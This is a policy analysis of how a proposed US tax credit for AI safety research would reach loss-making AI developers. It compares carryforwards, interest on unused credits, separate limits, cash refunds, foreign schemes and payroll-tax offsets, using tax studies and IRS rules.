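Companies used 97% of their research deductions immediately, but only 56% of their research credits. Part of this gap comes from the assumption that a loss is spread evenly across all of a company's deductions. If a company has $100 of income and $125 of deductions, $25 of them for research, the method treats a fifth of each deduction as unused. It therefore counts $20 of the research deduction as used immediately, even though the company would have owed no tax without it. None of the company's credits count as used immediately, because it has no tax bill to apply them to.

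Among companies that were both young and small, the shares used at once were 69% for deductions and 14% for credits.

The study also gives the combined present value of the deduction and the credit for each dollar of research. On paper, the average company was entitled to 41 cents. Companies that were profitable in the year of the research received 39 cents on average, while loss-making companies received 27 cents. Young, small loss-making companies received 23 cents. As a result, research cost loss-making companies about 24% more after tax than if they could have used the full deduction and credit immediately, according to the April version of the paper by Pecoraro and colleagues.

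Most of the 41 cents came from the deduction, which was worth up to 35 cents per dollar at the tax rate of the time. The average credit was worth about 6.5 cents. The gap between 39 and 27 cents therefore results mostly from delayed deductions, so it is less informative about a safety credit than the figures for credits alone.

The figures in the April version are worse. They show the average pattern of use over ten years, which the researchers needed to estimate the cost of refunds. On average, companies used about 57% of their credits in the first year, 68% by the fifth and 72% by the tenth. Over the nine years after the first, they used only about 36% of the credits they had left.

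That average includes profitable companies that had reached the 75% limit. The companies that carried forward both deductions and credits were mostly making losses, and they used about 10% of those credits within five years and 20% within the full 20 years. At the 20-year rate, a developer would use $5 million of the example credit and lose the other $20 million.

The 20-year figure is mostly a projection. The returns end in 2017, so the researchers could follow credits from 2012 for six years and credits from 2016 for only two. To project the rest, they grouped companies by how often they had made losses or reached the credit limit, and assumed that each group's rate of use would gradually move towards the average. They report finding the same slow use of new carryforwards with another projection method. The finding that companies used only 10% within five years is still more reliable, because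 it relies less on projection.

### Why a fast-growing AI lab may be different

Most companies in the study were much older and smaller than a frontier AI developer. The researchers counted a company as young if it was less than 19 years old and as large if it had more than about $20 million of assets, so their "large" group includes both mid-sized manufacturers and the biggest technology companies. The closest comparison is probably large loss-making companies no more than five years old. These received 26 cents per dollar of research, according to Pecoraro and colleagues, close to the 27 cents for all loss-making companies.

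The sample also leaves out companies that started or closed between 2010 and 2017. Pecoraro and colleagues report that 35% of the research companies in the sample were making losses in 2012, compared with 56% of those left out, so the results for US companies as a whole would probably be worse.

A successful AI developer could do much better than the study suggests. Most companies that make losses year after year stay small or fail, whereas a frontier developer could go from large losses to tens of billions of dollars of profit within a few years. The study has no separate group for such companies. But a developer that grows this quickly also earns larger research credits and, if its share price rises, gets larger deductions for its employees' shares.

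The tax rules have also changed. Between 2012 and 2016, the corporate tax rate was 35%, companies could apply losses to the previous two years, and past losses could cancel all of a year's income. A company with enough past losses therefore owed no regular tax and couldn't use any credits. Past losses can now cancel only 80% of a year's income, which leaves some tax for credits to cancel from the first profitable year, but at the 21% rate a company owes less tax on each dollar of taxable income.

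An example from the study shows how these changes interact. A company has income of $50 a year, $85 of past losses, $20 of old credits and a new credit of $1.50. Under the old rules, it would start using credits in its second profitable year and reach the new one in its fourth. Under current rules, it starts in its first profitable year but doesn't reach the new credit until its fifth. The 80% cap lets the company start using its old credits sooner, but the lower tax rate means it takes longer to use them all.

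The study therefore gives a reason to doubt that a developer will use a credit soon after becoming profitable, but it can't supply the shares for the formula. An analyst should estimate the shares from forecasts of the developer's own income, older credits and share deductions, and use the study's figures as a pessimistic check.

### Does delay matter to a company with plenty of cash?

Some AI developers have so much cash that waiting for a $25 million tax saving might seem harmless. At a 4% return, Anthropic's cash would earn enough interest in about a week to pay for all $100 million of safety work, so it wouldn't have to cancel a safety project because the saving was late.

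Pecoraro and colleagues note that refunds matter most to companies short of cash, because a refund turns a distant tax saving into money they can spend now. A developer with billions of dollars in the bank isn't short of cash, which is a good argument against treating the credit as a source of funds.

But for such a company the credit works only by making safety work cheaper, and delay reduces that saving. If the developer must wait 15 years to use the credit, the credit lowers the cost of the work by 13.6% instead of 25%, regardless of how much cash the developer has.

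Having plenty of cash affects the choice of interest rate. If the developer would otherwise leave the money in government bonds, a rate of about 4% is right. If it would otherwise buy computing power that it expects to earn far more, the rate should be higher, and delay costs it more. The higher rate may well apply to a company that is raising tens of billions of dollars to build data centres, despite its large bank balance.

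The Congressional Research Service reports that companies increase spending on ordinary research by 1% to 4% for each 1% fall in its cost. At the bottom of that range, a 25% fall in cost would lead to about 25% more safety work, and a 13.6% fall to about 14% more. This is only a rough guide, since safety work often doesn't lead to a product and so could respond less. Either way, the delay would remove almost half of the effect.

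Cash also doesn't stop a credit from expiring. So the claim is roughly right for a wait of two or three years, which reduces the credit's value by about a tenth at 4.2%, but wrong for a developer with years of losses ahead or billions of dollars of older credits.

### What a valuation allowance tells an outsider

A company records an unused credit as an asset, minus a valuation allowance for any part that it is more than 50% likely never to use. A run of recent losses makes it hard for the company to argue that it will have enough taxable income to use the credit.

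A developer with a full allowance would record the example credit as a $25 million asset and then subtract $25 million, so its reported profit would be the same as if it had never earned the credit. If its prospects later improved, it could remove the allowance and report a $25 million gain, possibly years before the credit reduced a tax payment.

This could weaken the incentive further if executives pay more attention to reported profit than to distant tax savings. The safety work would lower profit in the year the company did it, and any gain from the credit would appear later, perhaps under different management.

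An allowance is a poor measure of what a credit is worth. Suppose a developer has a 45% chance of using the example credit in five years and will otherwise lose it. Its accounts would show the credit at zero, but the credit's present value at 4.2% is about $9.2 million. Accounts can also overstate a credit's value, because accounting rules don't discount future tax savings. If a company was confident of using the credit in 19 years, its accounts would show the full $25 million, although the credit would be worth about $11.5 million today.

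For someone judging a proposed credit, the reasons for an allowance are more useful than its size. A developer might record one because it expects losses for years, or because it expects profits but has too many older credits. Lifting the 75% limit would help only in the second case.

### Paying interest on unused credits or changing the limit

Congress could reduce the cost of waiting without paying out cash by letting unused credits grow with interest. At 4.2% a year, the example credit would grow to about $38 million after ten years and $46 million after 15. A developer that discounts future money at the same rate would lose nothing by waiting, provided it eventually used the credit. Britain has done something similar for oil companies, allowing them to increase unused losses by 10% a year for a limited number of years.

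Paying interest on carried-forward credits would also be less risky for the government than refunding them. A developer that failed before it owed tax would receive nothing, whereas with a refund it would already have the money.

Congress would need to decide which credits earn interest. If research credits earned interest as well as the safety credit, $4 billion of research credits would grow by about $167 million in the first year, more than half of the $315 million that the developer in the example can use. The developer would then take much longer to reach its safety credit, which might expire first. Limiting interest to the safety credit would avoid this. Congress could also remove the 20-year expiry date, since interest is worth nothing if the credit expires unused.

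If Congress instead removed the general business credit limit, one of the Congressional Research Service's options, the developer in the example could use $420 million of credits a year, up from $315 million. It would reach the example credit after 12 years rather than 15. Most of the immediate benefit would come from using the older research credits, which reward work the developer has already done.

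A narrower change would do more for safety spending at a lower cost. Congress could let only the safety credit offset the quarter of the tax bill that business credits can't currently reduce. In the developer's first profitable year, that quarter is $105 million, enough to absorb four years of the example credits. The developer could use them immediately, however many research credits it had. This has some precedent, since section 38 of the Internal Revenue Code already applies the limit separately to certain credits.

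The table compares these options for the developer with $4 billion of older credits and a steady income of $10 billion from year 3.

| Rule | Years of waiting | Value at 4.2% ($m) | Value at 10% ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current law | 15 | 13.6 | 6.0 |
| No limit on any business credit | 12 | 15.3 | 8.0 |
| 4.2% interest on the safety credit | 15 | 25.0 | 11.0 |
| Separate limit for the safety credit | 3 | 22.1 | 18.8 |

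Interest works best for a developer whose discount rate is close to the interest rate the government pays. For a developer that could earn 10% elsewhere, the separate limit is worth far more than interest because it shortens the wait. Congress could combine the two, which would make the example credit worth about $21 million even at a 10% discount rate, but the developer would still receive nothing until it had a tax bill.

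## Paying the credit in cash

If Congress made the safety credit refundable, a developer that owed no tax could receive the full $25 million example credit soon after filing its tax return. The credit's value to the developer with $4 billion of older credits would rise from $13.6 million to about $24 million.

Studies of refundable credits have found large increases in research at small companies, many of which were short of cash. A large AI developer would probably respond much less, but a refund would still make its safety work cheaper. Refunds would be worth the most to developers that expect many more years of losses.

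### Full, partial, capped and delayed refunds

A full refund gives a loss-making developer almost the same incentive as a profitable one, but the money arrives later. A profitable company can use the credit to reduce the tax instalments it pays during the year, whereas a loss-making company has to file its return and wait for the refund. A $25 million refund that arrives a year later is worth $24.0 million at a 4.2% interest rate and $22.7 million at 10%.

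Congress could limit the cost by refunding only part of the credit, say 40%, and letting the developer carry the rest forward. It could also cap the refund per company, or pay refunds only to small companies. Or it could refund whatever credit a developer still hasn't used after three years. Developers that fail before then would get nothing, but the others would know the latest date they would be paid.

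The table applies these designs to the developer that would otherwise wait 15 years. The last column shows what the credit on one more dollar of safety spending is worth today.

| Refund design | Cash paid ($m) | Value at 4.2% ($m) | Value at 10% ($m) | Credit on an extra $1, at 4.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refund, or small companies only | 0 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 13.6 cents |
| Up to $5m per company | 5 | 15.6 | 9.3 | 13.6 cents |
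| 40% of the credit | 10 | 17.7 | 12.7 | 17.7 cents |
| In full, after three years | 25 | 21.2 | 17.1 | 21.2 cents |
| In full, with the first return | 25 | 24.0 | 22.7 | 24.0 cents |

A refund capped at $5 million gives a large developer little reason to do more safety research. The developer reaches the cap with its first $20 million of safety spending, which it would probably have spent anyway. Any further spending earns a credit that the developer must wait 15 years to use, so another project costs the same as it would with no refund. A 40% refund costs the Treasury twice as much in cash, but it makes every additional project cheaper.

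A cap makes more sense if the aim is to help small companies, since a start-up that spends $2 million on safety would not reach it. The payroll-tax offset for very young, small companies already works much like a small capped refund.

The delayed refund compares well with the full refund. At a 4.2% discount rate, the developer loses less than $3 million by waiting, and the Treasury avoids paying companies that close within three years. The delay costs the developer more if it discounts future money at 10%.

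Giving the safety credit a separate limit would also shorten the wait, without any cash payment. If the developer expects to owe tax in three years, a separate limit would make the credit worth $22.1 million, and a full refund would add only about $2 million to that. For a developer ten years from its first tax bill, a full refund would add more than $7 million.

### How the US pays credits in cash today

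The US already pays some business credits in cash through a procedure called elective payment. A company chooses, on its tax return, to have the IRS treat the credit as tax already paid. If it has a $25 million credit and a $10 million tax bill, it has overpaid by $15 million, which the IRS refunds. If it owes no tax, it gets the full $25 million.

Paying the credit in cash would solve most of the problems that reduce the value of a carried-forward credit. The developer would get the money regardless of its past losses, and wouldn't have to use up its research credits first. The general business credit limit would no longer delay the safety credit either.

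The broadest example is the advanced manufacturing investment credit, which Congress created in the CHIPS Act of 2022 for companies that build semiconductor plants. Any company that earns this credit, regardless of the company's size, can take it in cash.

According to the IRS's *Elective Payment of Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit* (2024), a company normally has to start using its new equipment before it can register the investment with the IRS online. It provides evidence of the investment and receives a registration number, which it needs to elect payment on its tax return. The IRS recommended registering at least 120 days before filing, to leave time for questions.

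Companies asked the IRS to let one registration cover a project with several plants or last for several years. The IRS refused both requests because it thought the changes would increase the risk of fraud and overpayment. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 26, §48D*, a company that receives too much must repay the excess, plus a 20% penalty unless it had reasonable cause.

Congress has been more selective with energy credits. The tax code section that governs them, *Elective payment of applicable credits*, gives the cash option mainly to organisations that don't normally pay income tax. A city-owned power company, for example, can file a return just to claim its refund, as the American Public Power Association's *Elective Pay Blueprint for Public Power* (2025) explains. Ordinary businesses can take cash only for hydrogen production, carbon capture and certain kinds of manufacturing, according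 to Grant Thornton's *Final refundable energy credit rules add flexibility*.

A safety credit could copy this feature too. Some nonprofits do AI safety research, but they usually owe no income tax and so would never benefit from a nonrefundable credit. Elective payment would let them claim the credit on the same terms as a developer.

For 2008 and 2009, Congress also let companies claim a limited refund of unused research credits from before 2006 if they gave up a faster deduction for new equipment, according to the Congressional Research Service. The refunds helped companies through a recession, but they paid for research that was at least two years old. Refunding only new safety credits would avoid paying for past work.

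### OpenAI's request for the chip credit

In October 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to work with Congress on extending the chip credit to AI data centres, AI servers and parts for the electricity grid. The company's chief global affairs officer argued that this would lower the cost of capital and attract private investment (Lehane, 2025). The credit was worth 35% of the investment, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025).

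The request shows how valuable a cash credit could be to the AI industry. Lehane put the planned investment in OpenAI's Stargate data centres at more than $400 billion over three years. If all of that qualified, a 35% credit on $400 billion would be $140 billion, or 5,600 times the example credit. Much of it might not qualify, and the credit would go to the owners of the buildings and equipment, who often don't include OpenAI. But those owners could take the credit in cash even if they were making losses.

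Expanding the credit would probably require a new law, as Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI asks U.S. to expand CHIPS Act tax credit* points out. The existing credit also excludes projects that begin construction after the end of 2026, so Congress would have to extend that deadline too.

In a November 2025 letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that taxpayers could bear the risk while executives and investors kept the profits. She noted that OpenAI had lost $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025, more than three dollars for every dollar of revenue. She supported tax credits in general but asked whether AI companies should receive this one.

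The same objection applies to a refundable safety credit, since it would send public money to companies that might fail, but the risk is smaller than with a loan guarantee. If the government guarantees a loan for a data centre and the borrower fails, taxpayers have to repay the lender. With a refund, the developer must spend $100 million on safety work before it receives $25 million. If it then fails, the Treasury loses any chance of collecting tax from it later, but the research has been done. Under the plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation, the developer would also have had to publish it.

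The objection is stronger if the work has little value outside the company. Safeguards for one developer's own models may be useless once the company closes, but a published method for testing dangerous capabilities could still help its competitors. A nonrefundable credit would pay a failed developer nothing for either kind of work.

### Refunds in other countries

Britain, Canada, France and Australia all refund some research credits, but they treat large companies very differently. The table shows each country's main rules at the end of 2025 and how much cash a large, loss-making developer would receive there for $100 million of qualifying research.

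| Country | Main rule for refunds | Cash on $100m of research |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 20% taxable credit, refundable for companies of any size | $16.2m, subject to a payroll-based cap |
| Canada | 35% refundable credit on up to C$3m of spending, for smaller Canadian-controlled private companies | None |
| France | 30% credit on up to €100m of spending, which large companies can cash after three years | $30m, about four years later |
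| Australia | 43.5% refundable credit for companies with turnover below A$20m | None |

The British credit comes to 16.2% after the government withholds 19% tax on it. Smaller loss-making companies that devote at least 30% of their spending to research can get up to about 27%.

France is the most generous to a large developer, even with the four-year wait. At a 4.2% interest rate, $30 million paid in four years is worth about $25.5 million today, more than the full US refund in the example. France pays smaller companies immediately. Rao and Simcoe note in *Tax Incentives for Research & Development* that a credit on all research spending, like those in France and Canada, is easier to understand than the US credit on increases in spending, but costs more.

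Canada combines a C$3 million cap with a partial refund. Above the cap, the credit rate falls to 15%, and some smaller companies can get 40% of that credit in cash, according to the OECD. The 2025 budget proposed doubling the cap, but even C$6 million is tiny compared with what a frontier developer spends. Such a developer would get no refund anyway, because Canada withdraws the higher rate as a company's capital grows.

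The Australian credit is worth less than its rate suggests, because it replaces the ordinary deduction for research. For a small company taxed at 25%, the deduction would have been worth 25 cents per dollar of research spending, so the extra benefit is 18.5 cents. Larger companies get a nonrefundable credit. Australia also publishes how much research spending each company claims, and Congress could do the same if it wanted the public to see which developers were using a safety credit.

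### False claims in Britain

A refundable credit is more attractive to fraudsters than a nonrefundable one because it pays cash for invented research even if the company owes no tax. Pecoraro and colleagues cite the British government's warnings about abuse of its credit for smaller companies as a reason for caution.

HM Revenue & Customs, the UK tax authority, checked a random sample of claims for 2020–21. It estimated that error and fraud accounted for 16.7% of the cost of its research tax reliefs, or £1.13 billion. The rate was 24.4% in the scheme for smaller companies and 3.6% in the scheme for large ones.

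At the time, both schemes paid cash to loss-making companies, so refunds alone can't explain the difference. The scheme for smaller companies was more generous and attracted tens of thousands of claims, many of them prepared by advisers who took a share of the money. HM Revenue & Customs has since put more staff on checks and required companies to describe their projects in detail, and its later estimates are lower.

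A safety credit would have far fewer claimants. The IRS could examine every claim from the handful of frontier developers, and none of them is likely to invent a research team. A developer is more likely to label ordinary product work as safety research. Rao and Simcoe discuss a study estimating that about a quarter of the research spending companies reported under a large Chinese subsidy was really other spending. They think this is probably an upper bound for countries with weaker incentives and better audits.

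Companies can relabel product work as qualifying work under any credit, but a refund lets a company with no tax bill profit from doing so immediately. If a quarter of the $100 million in the example were really product work, the government would pay $6.25 million for work that didn't qualify. Smaller claimants would be harder to check. A payroll-based cap like Britain's would help, because a company with almost no employees could then receive almost no refund.

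### Evidence from Canada and Britain

The closest evidence on refunds comes from a Canadian reform in 2004. *Tax Credits and Small Firm R&D Spending* (Agrawal, Rosell and Simcoe, 2020) finds that the reform led eligible companies to increase their research spending by 17%. The effect was larger for companies that owed no tax and so took the credit as a refund.

Canada already had a 35% refundable credit for smaller companies, on spending up to a limit that fell as their income rose. The limit was C$4 million minus ten times the previous year's taxable income, with a maximum of C$2 million. The reform raised the C$4 million to C$5 million, so the limit for a company with C$300,000 of taxable income the year before rose from C$1 million to C$2 million.

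Suppose the same company owed no tax. Before the reform, its second million dollars of research earned a 20% credit that it could only carry forward. After the reform, the same research earned C$350,000 in cash.

The researchers compared changes in spending at companies that gained from the new formula with those at similar companies that didn't. This removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a growing economy. They found that companies increased spending on outside contractors more than on their own researchers. An earlier version of the paper, *Do Tax Credits Affect R&D Expenditures by Small Firms?* (2014), suggests that small companies are reluctant to hire permanent staff for a project that may not lead to another. Companies that had recently bought research equipment also responded more than those that hadn't.

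The British evidence shows an even larger effect. In 2008, Britain doubled the size limits for its more generous scheme, raising the asset limit from €43 million to €86 million. Loss-making companies in this scheme could exchange their losses for cash, which large companies couldn't do until 2013.

*Do tax incentives increase firm innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, 2020) compares companies just below the new limit with companies just above it, which should be much alike except for their access to the scheme. It uses their assets from 2007, before they had much reason to adjust them. It finds that research spending more than doubled at the companies below the limit and that patents rose by about 60%.

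The increase in patents suggests that companies weren't just relabelling other costs as research. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues also estimate that British research tax relief between 2006 and 2011 produced about $2 of private research for every $1 of public money. The published version, *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?* (2023), finds that the large effects came from companies with limited access to finance.

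Neither study measures the effect of refunds alone. The Canadian reform made the credit refundable and also raised its rate from 20% to 35% for the spending it affected. The British reform gave companies a larger deduction along with the option of cash. The stronger response among Canadian companies that took refunds suggests that refunds themselves had an effect, but companies with no tax bill may differ from profitable ones in other ways too.

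### Would a lab with billions respond?

These results probably don't carry over to large AI developers. The Canadian companies had average revenue of about $1.2 million a year, and the British ones were also small by the standards of frontier AI. A refund can give small companies money they couldn't borrow, whereas a large AI developer would benefit only from the lower cost of the work. At its third-quarter rate, OpenAI loses $25 million about every five hours, so a refund of that size wouldn't determine whether it could afford a safety team.

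The best guide to the effect of the lower cost is a 14-country study, which Rao and Simcoe review. When the cost of research fell by 1%, small companies increased their research by about 1.4% and large companies by about 0.5%. The figure for large companies is well below the range of 1% to 4% that the Congressional Research Service gives for companies in general.

For the developer with older credits, a full refund would cut the cost of $100 million of safety work by 12%, from $86.4 million to $76 million. The developer would then do about 6% more safety work if it responded like a typical large company, or about 17% more if it responded like a small one.

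The refund would therefore produce about $6 million of extra safety work at an additional public cost of more than $10 million. (Whether the developer would also spend more on capabilities depends partly on how much of the safety work it would have done anyway.) The refund could still be worth its cost. Rao and Simcoe give the example of a $10 project that is worth $4 to the company and $20 to society. The government should be willing to contribute $6, even though this produces only $4 of private spending.

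The same reasoning applies if safety research protects people who aren't the developer's customers. But that reasoning depends on the extra work being useful, and the studies of ordinary research can't show whether a given safety project reduces risk.

The case for refunds is stronger for small companies that specialise in safety. They are more like the companies in the Canadian and British studies, and a refund might let them hire people they couldn't otherwise afford. Limiting refunds to small companies would keep the cost low but leave the largest developers' incentives unchanged.

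### What refunds would cost

Pecoraro and colleagues estimate that refunding one year's research credits, worth $12 billion, would cost the government about $3.3 billion over ten years. Without refunds, companies would use $6.8 billion of the credits immediately and another $1.9 billion over the next nine years. With refunds, the government would pay the full $12 billion at the start.

About 97% of the extra $3.3 billion would go to companies with more than roughly $20 million of assets. Young, small companies lose the most from having to wait, but they would receive only 2%. Large companies less than 19 years old, which would include OpenAI and Anthropic, would receive 44%.

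The estimate covers one year's credits. If Congress made the credit permanently refundable and companies earned $12 billion of credits every year, the cost over the first ten years would be about $39 billion, assuming the same pattern of use. That is more than ten times the one-year figure because companies would have had less time to use the credits they earned late in the period.

The research credit has also grown. The Congressional Research Service reports a forecast that the credit will reduce federal revenue by $188.9 billion between 2025 and 2029, or about $38 billion a year. At that size, permanent refunds could cost well over $100 billion over ten years. The estimate by Pecoraro and colleagues also assumes that refunds wouldn't lead companies to do more research, so the cost would be higher if they did.

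A safety credit would be much smaller, but refunds would add more to the cost of each dollar of credit if most claimants were making losses. The average company in the study would use 72% of its credits within ten years anyway, so at that rate, making the $25 million example credit refundable would cost an extra $7 million over the period. The developer with a 15-year wait would use none of its credit within ten years, so a refund would cost the full $25 million. Refunding a developer that expected to use the credit in three years would add nothing to the ten-year total, because the developer would only receive the same money earlier.

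Anyone estimating a bill's cost should therefore forecast the likely claimants' tax positions instead of applying the average for research credits.

### Company accounts and minimum taxes

A refundable credit can increase a developer's reported profit much sooner than a nonrefundable one. Companies usually treat a nonrefundable credit as part of their income tax, and a developer with a full valuation allowance reports no gain from it. Companies usually treat a refundable credit like a government grant, since they receive the money whether or not they owe tax. The developer could therefore record the $25 million in the year it does the safety work, either as income or as a reduction in its research costs.

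Paying the credit in cash may strengthen the incentive if the credit appears in the budget of the team that does the research. Britain designed its credit for large companies to appear in profit before tax so that managers would consider it when deciding how much research to do.

Paying the credit in cash could also increase a company's bill under the US corporate minimum tax, which is based on the profit in the company's accounts. For a company that pays this tax, an extra $25 million of accounting profit could add up to $3.75 million. Congress told companies to ignore elective payments for chip plants and energy projects when they calculate the minimum tax. A refundable safety credit would need the same exception.

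Many other countries apply a separate global minimum tax, under which multinational groups with at least €750 million of revenue should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in each country. The Congressional Research Service notes that the rules treat refundable credits as grants but nonrefundable credits as reductions in tax.

The difference can be large. Suppose a group has $1 billion of profit in one country and owes $160 million of tax there before credits, a rate of 16%. A nonrefundable $25 million credit cuts its tax to $135 million and its rate to 13.5%, so it could face a top-up of about $15 million. If the credit is refundable, the group's tax stays at $160 million and its profit rises to $1.025 billion, so its rate is 15.6% and it owes no top-up. A credit generally counts as refundable under these rules if the company can get the cash within four years, so a three-year wait like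 France's qualifies.

This gives other countries a good reason to prefer refundable credits, but it matters less for a US safety credit. The countries behind the global tax have agreed to exempt groups with US parent companies, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, from its main top-up charges. A developer with no profit would owe no top-up tax. The more favourable treatment would mainly benefit profitable foreign groups that do safety research in the United States.

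## Setting the credit against payroll tax

Congress could let a developer use a safety credit against payroll tax, which even a company without profits owes. The research credit already has such an option for start-ups, but the large AI developers don't qualify for it. Even if they did, its yearly cap of $500,000 would cover only 2% of the example credit.

Without a cap, an offset could work well for a developer with a large, well-paid staff. A company with 5,000 employees paid $500,000 each owes about $93 million in payroll tax a year, more than three times the $25 million credit. The offset would do much less for a developer that spends most of its money on computing.

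### How the start-up option works

Payroll tax pays for Social Security and Medicare, and employers and employees each owe half of it. The start-up option, in section 41(h) of the tax code, reduces only the employer's half. It has been available since the 2016 tax year.

A start-up first calculates its research credit on Form 6765 in the ordinary way. On the same form, it chooses how much of the credit to use against payroll tax, and it files the form with its income tax return. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 6765* (2025) set the maximum at $500,000 a year and let a company make this choice in up to five years. A corporation can't apply more to payroll tax than the business credits it has left unused at the end of the year, so it can't move any credit that it can use against income tax.

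The company must make this choice by the deadline for its return, including any extension. It can't change that choice on an amended return, according to the IRS's *Qualified small business payroll tax credit for increasing research activities*. A start-up that learns of the option after the deadline can only carry that year's credit forward.

The credit first reduces the employer's Social Security tax, by up to $250,000 a quarter, and then its Medicare tax. Any remaining credit carries over to the next quarter. Under the statute reproduced in San José State University's *§41*, the company can still deduct the full payroll tax, including the part the credit cancelled.

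The saving starts in the first quarter that begins after the company files its income tax return. In an example from the IRS's *Instructions for Form 8974* (2024), a company files its 2024 return on March 17, 2025 and first uses the credit against payroll tax for April to June. For research done in January 2024, the wait is about 15 months. If the company had taken an extension and filed in October, the saving would have started in January 2026.

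The Congressional Research Service report is unreliable on these rules too. One passage still gives the pre-2023 cap of $250,000, and another states that a corporation can use only the credits it carried forward from the previous year, which would leave a company in its first year with nothing.

### Four companies and the gross-receipts test

To qualify, a company must have gross receipts of less than $5 million in the tax year. It must also have had no receipts before the five-year period that ends with that year. For 2026, that means none before 2022.

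The five years therefore run from a company's first receipts, not from its founding. The IRS's *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2017) describes a company that first had receipts in 2012 and took in $7 million in 2013 and $4 million in 2016. It qualified for 2016, because the $5 million limit applies only to the current year. It couldn't qualify for 2017, no matter how little it took in, because its five years had ended.

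Interest and dividends count as receipts, and there is no minimum amount. The Tax Adviser's *Gross receipts definition in R&D credit may limit its benefit to startups* (2017) gives the example of a company that was disqualified for 2016 because it earned $50 of bank interest in 2011, the year before its first sale.

Anthropic and OpenAI are both far over the $5 million revenue limit. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in that much about every 40 minutes. Neither could qualify through a small subsidiary, because the limit applies to related companies as a group.

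A highly valued new lab will usually fail too, even if it has no customers. A lab that has raised $1 billion and earns 4% on it receives $40 million a year in interest, eight times the limit. At that rate, any lab with more than $125 million in the bank is over the limit. A lab with $1 billion could stay under it by keeping its cash where it earned almost no interest, but it would give up about $35 million to claim at most $500,000.

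The IRS scales up the receipts of a short first year to a full year, so starting late in the year doesn't help. A lab that opens in November with $200 million earns about $1.3 million of interest by the end of December, which counts as $8 million of receipts.

A small safety company can qualify. Suppose one opens in 2026 with 20 researchers on $150,000 each and takes in $2 million during the year. A company with no earlier research spending gets a credit of 6% of its qualifying research spending, so this one would earn $180,000 if all its wages qualify. It would owe about $230,000 a year in employer payroll tax and could use the whole credit in less than ten months.

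The research credit excludes research that someone else pays for. A company that tests AI models under contract may therefore earn little or no credit for that work, depending on the terms. A safety credit would need its own rule to keep the company and its customer from both claiming the same work.

A 25% safety credit on the same $3 million of wages would be $750,000. With a $500,000 cap, the company would have to carry $250,000 forward against income tax. It would also need more than two years to use the other $500,000, because its payroll tax is $230,000 a year. Raising the cap would do little for this company until it hired more people.

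A nonprofit evaluator can't use the option because the law excludes tax-exempt organisations of any size, even though they have payroll tax to offset. A nonprofit with 30 staff on $150,000 each owes about $344,000 a year, the same as a company would. Congress has let charities that hire certain veterans take a credit against the same Social Security tax, so it could include nonprofits here too. They would also need to be eligible for the safety credit itself.

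### Bills to expand the option

Two bills from 2025 would make the option more generous, but neither would make much difference to a large AI developer.

The *American Innovation and Jobs Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill from Todd Young, a Republican, and Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, would raise the cap in steps to $750,000 for tax years starting after 2034. According to PolicyRisk, the first step is $500,000, the same as the present cap. BillTrack50 reports that the bill would also let start-ups qualify for eight years instead of five and raise the receipts limit to $15 million. A lab earning 4% interest could then hold up to $375 million in cash and still qualify. However, even the final cap is only 3% of the example credit.

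The *Research and Development Tax Credit Expansion Act of 2025* (Congress.wiki, 2025), a House bill from Democrat Joe Neguse, would raise the dollar limits with inflation after 2026. Congress Docket reports that it would also raise the size limit to $10 million and let companies offset federal unemployment tax. That tax is at most $420 a worker each year and usually far less, so offsetting it would help very little. The think tank ITIF, which published *Expand the R&D Credit for Pre-Profit Start-Ups* (2024), supported a similar 2023 bill.

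Congress.wiki (2025) lists no progress on the Senate bill after its introduction in May 2025, and the House bill does not appear to have advanced either. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them first.

### How many start-ups use it

Good evidence on take-up is scarce. Pecoraro and colleagues report that no corporation in their sample of tax returns chose the payroll option, but the sample is very unlikely to have included an eligible company.

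In 2016, the option's first year, a company could qualify only if it had no receipts before 2012. Every corporation in the sample had filed returns since 2010, so an eligible one would have needed to have no receipts in 2010 and 2011, not even bank interest. To qualify in 2017, it would have needed to have none in 2012 either. The sample also leaves out partnerships, which can use the option, and contains relatively few small companies.

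The result is therefore almost no evidence of whether eligible start-ups use the option. Compliance costs probably deter some of them. The Congressional Research Service cites a study which found that the cost of complying with the research credit's rules reduces use of the credit, and a start-up must comply with those rules before it can apply any of the credit to payroll tax. The IRS could provide much better evidence by publishing how many companies file Form 8974, which they need to claim the offset.

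### What an uncapped offset would reach

Suppose Congress let any developer use a safety credit against the entire employer share of its payroll tax, with no cap and no receipts test. Employers pay Social Security tax of 6.2% on each employee's wages up to $184,500 in 2026, and Medicare tax of 1.45% on all wages. The table shows the tax for a developer with 5,000 employees who each earn $500,000 a year.

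| Employer's tax in 2026 | Per employee | 5,000 employees |
|---|---|---|
| Social Security: 6.2% of $184,500 | $11,439 | $57.2m |
| Medicare: 1.45% of $500,000 | $7,250 | $36.3m |
| Total | $18,689 | $93.4m |

The developer could use the full $25 million credit in the example within about a year of filing. For a company that would otherwise wait 15 years to use the credit, this offset is worth nearly as much as a full refund.

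How soon the developer could use the credit would depend on when it filed its return. An employee on $500,000 reaches the Social Security limit in mid-May, so the developer pays most of its payroll tax in the first half of the year. Under the present timing rule, if it filed in March, it could use the whole credit against the roughly $27.5 million it would owe for April to June. If it filed in mid-April, it could not start using the credit until the July to September quarter, when it would owe only about $9 million of Medicare tax. About $7 million of the credit would be left at the end of the year.

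A much larger credit would exceed the developer's annual payroll tax. Spending $1 billion on safety would earn the developer a $250 million credit, which would take about two years and eight months to use. If it spent that much every year, it could use only 37% of each year's credit, and the unused credits would accumulate.

Like a capped refund, the offset would then give the developer no immediate reward for extra safety work, because its first $374 million of safety spending already earns enough credit to cancel its whole payroll tax. Congress would also have to keep the research credit out of the uncapped offset or apply the safety credit first. Otherwise, a research credit of $957 million, as in the earlier example, would use up this developer's payroll tax for more than ten years.

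### Pay in shares

The calculation changes if employees get much of their pay in shares. An employer owes payroll tax on the value of stock units when they turn into shares, and on the gain when employees exercise most kinds of options. Highly paid employees are already over the Social Security wage limit, so their shares mostly add Medicare tax.

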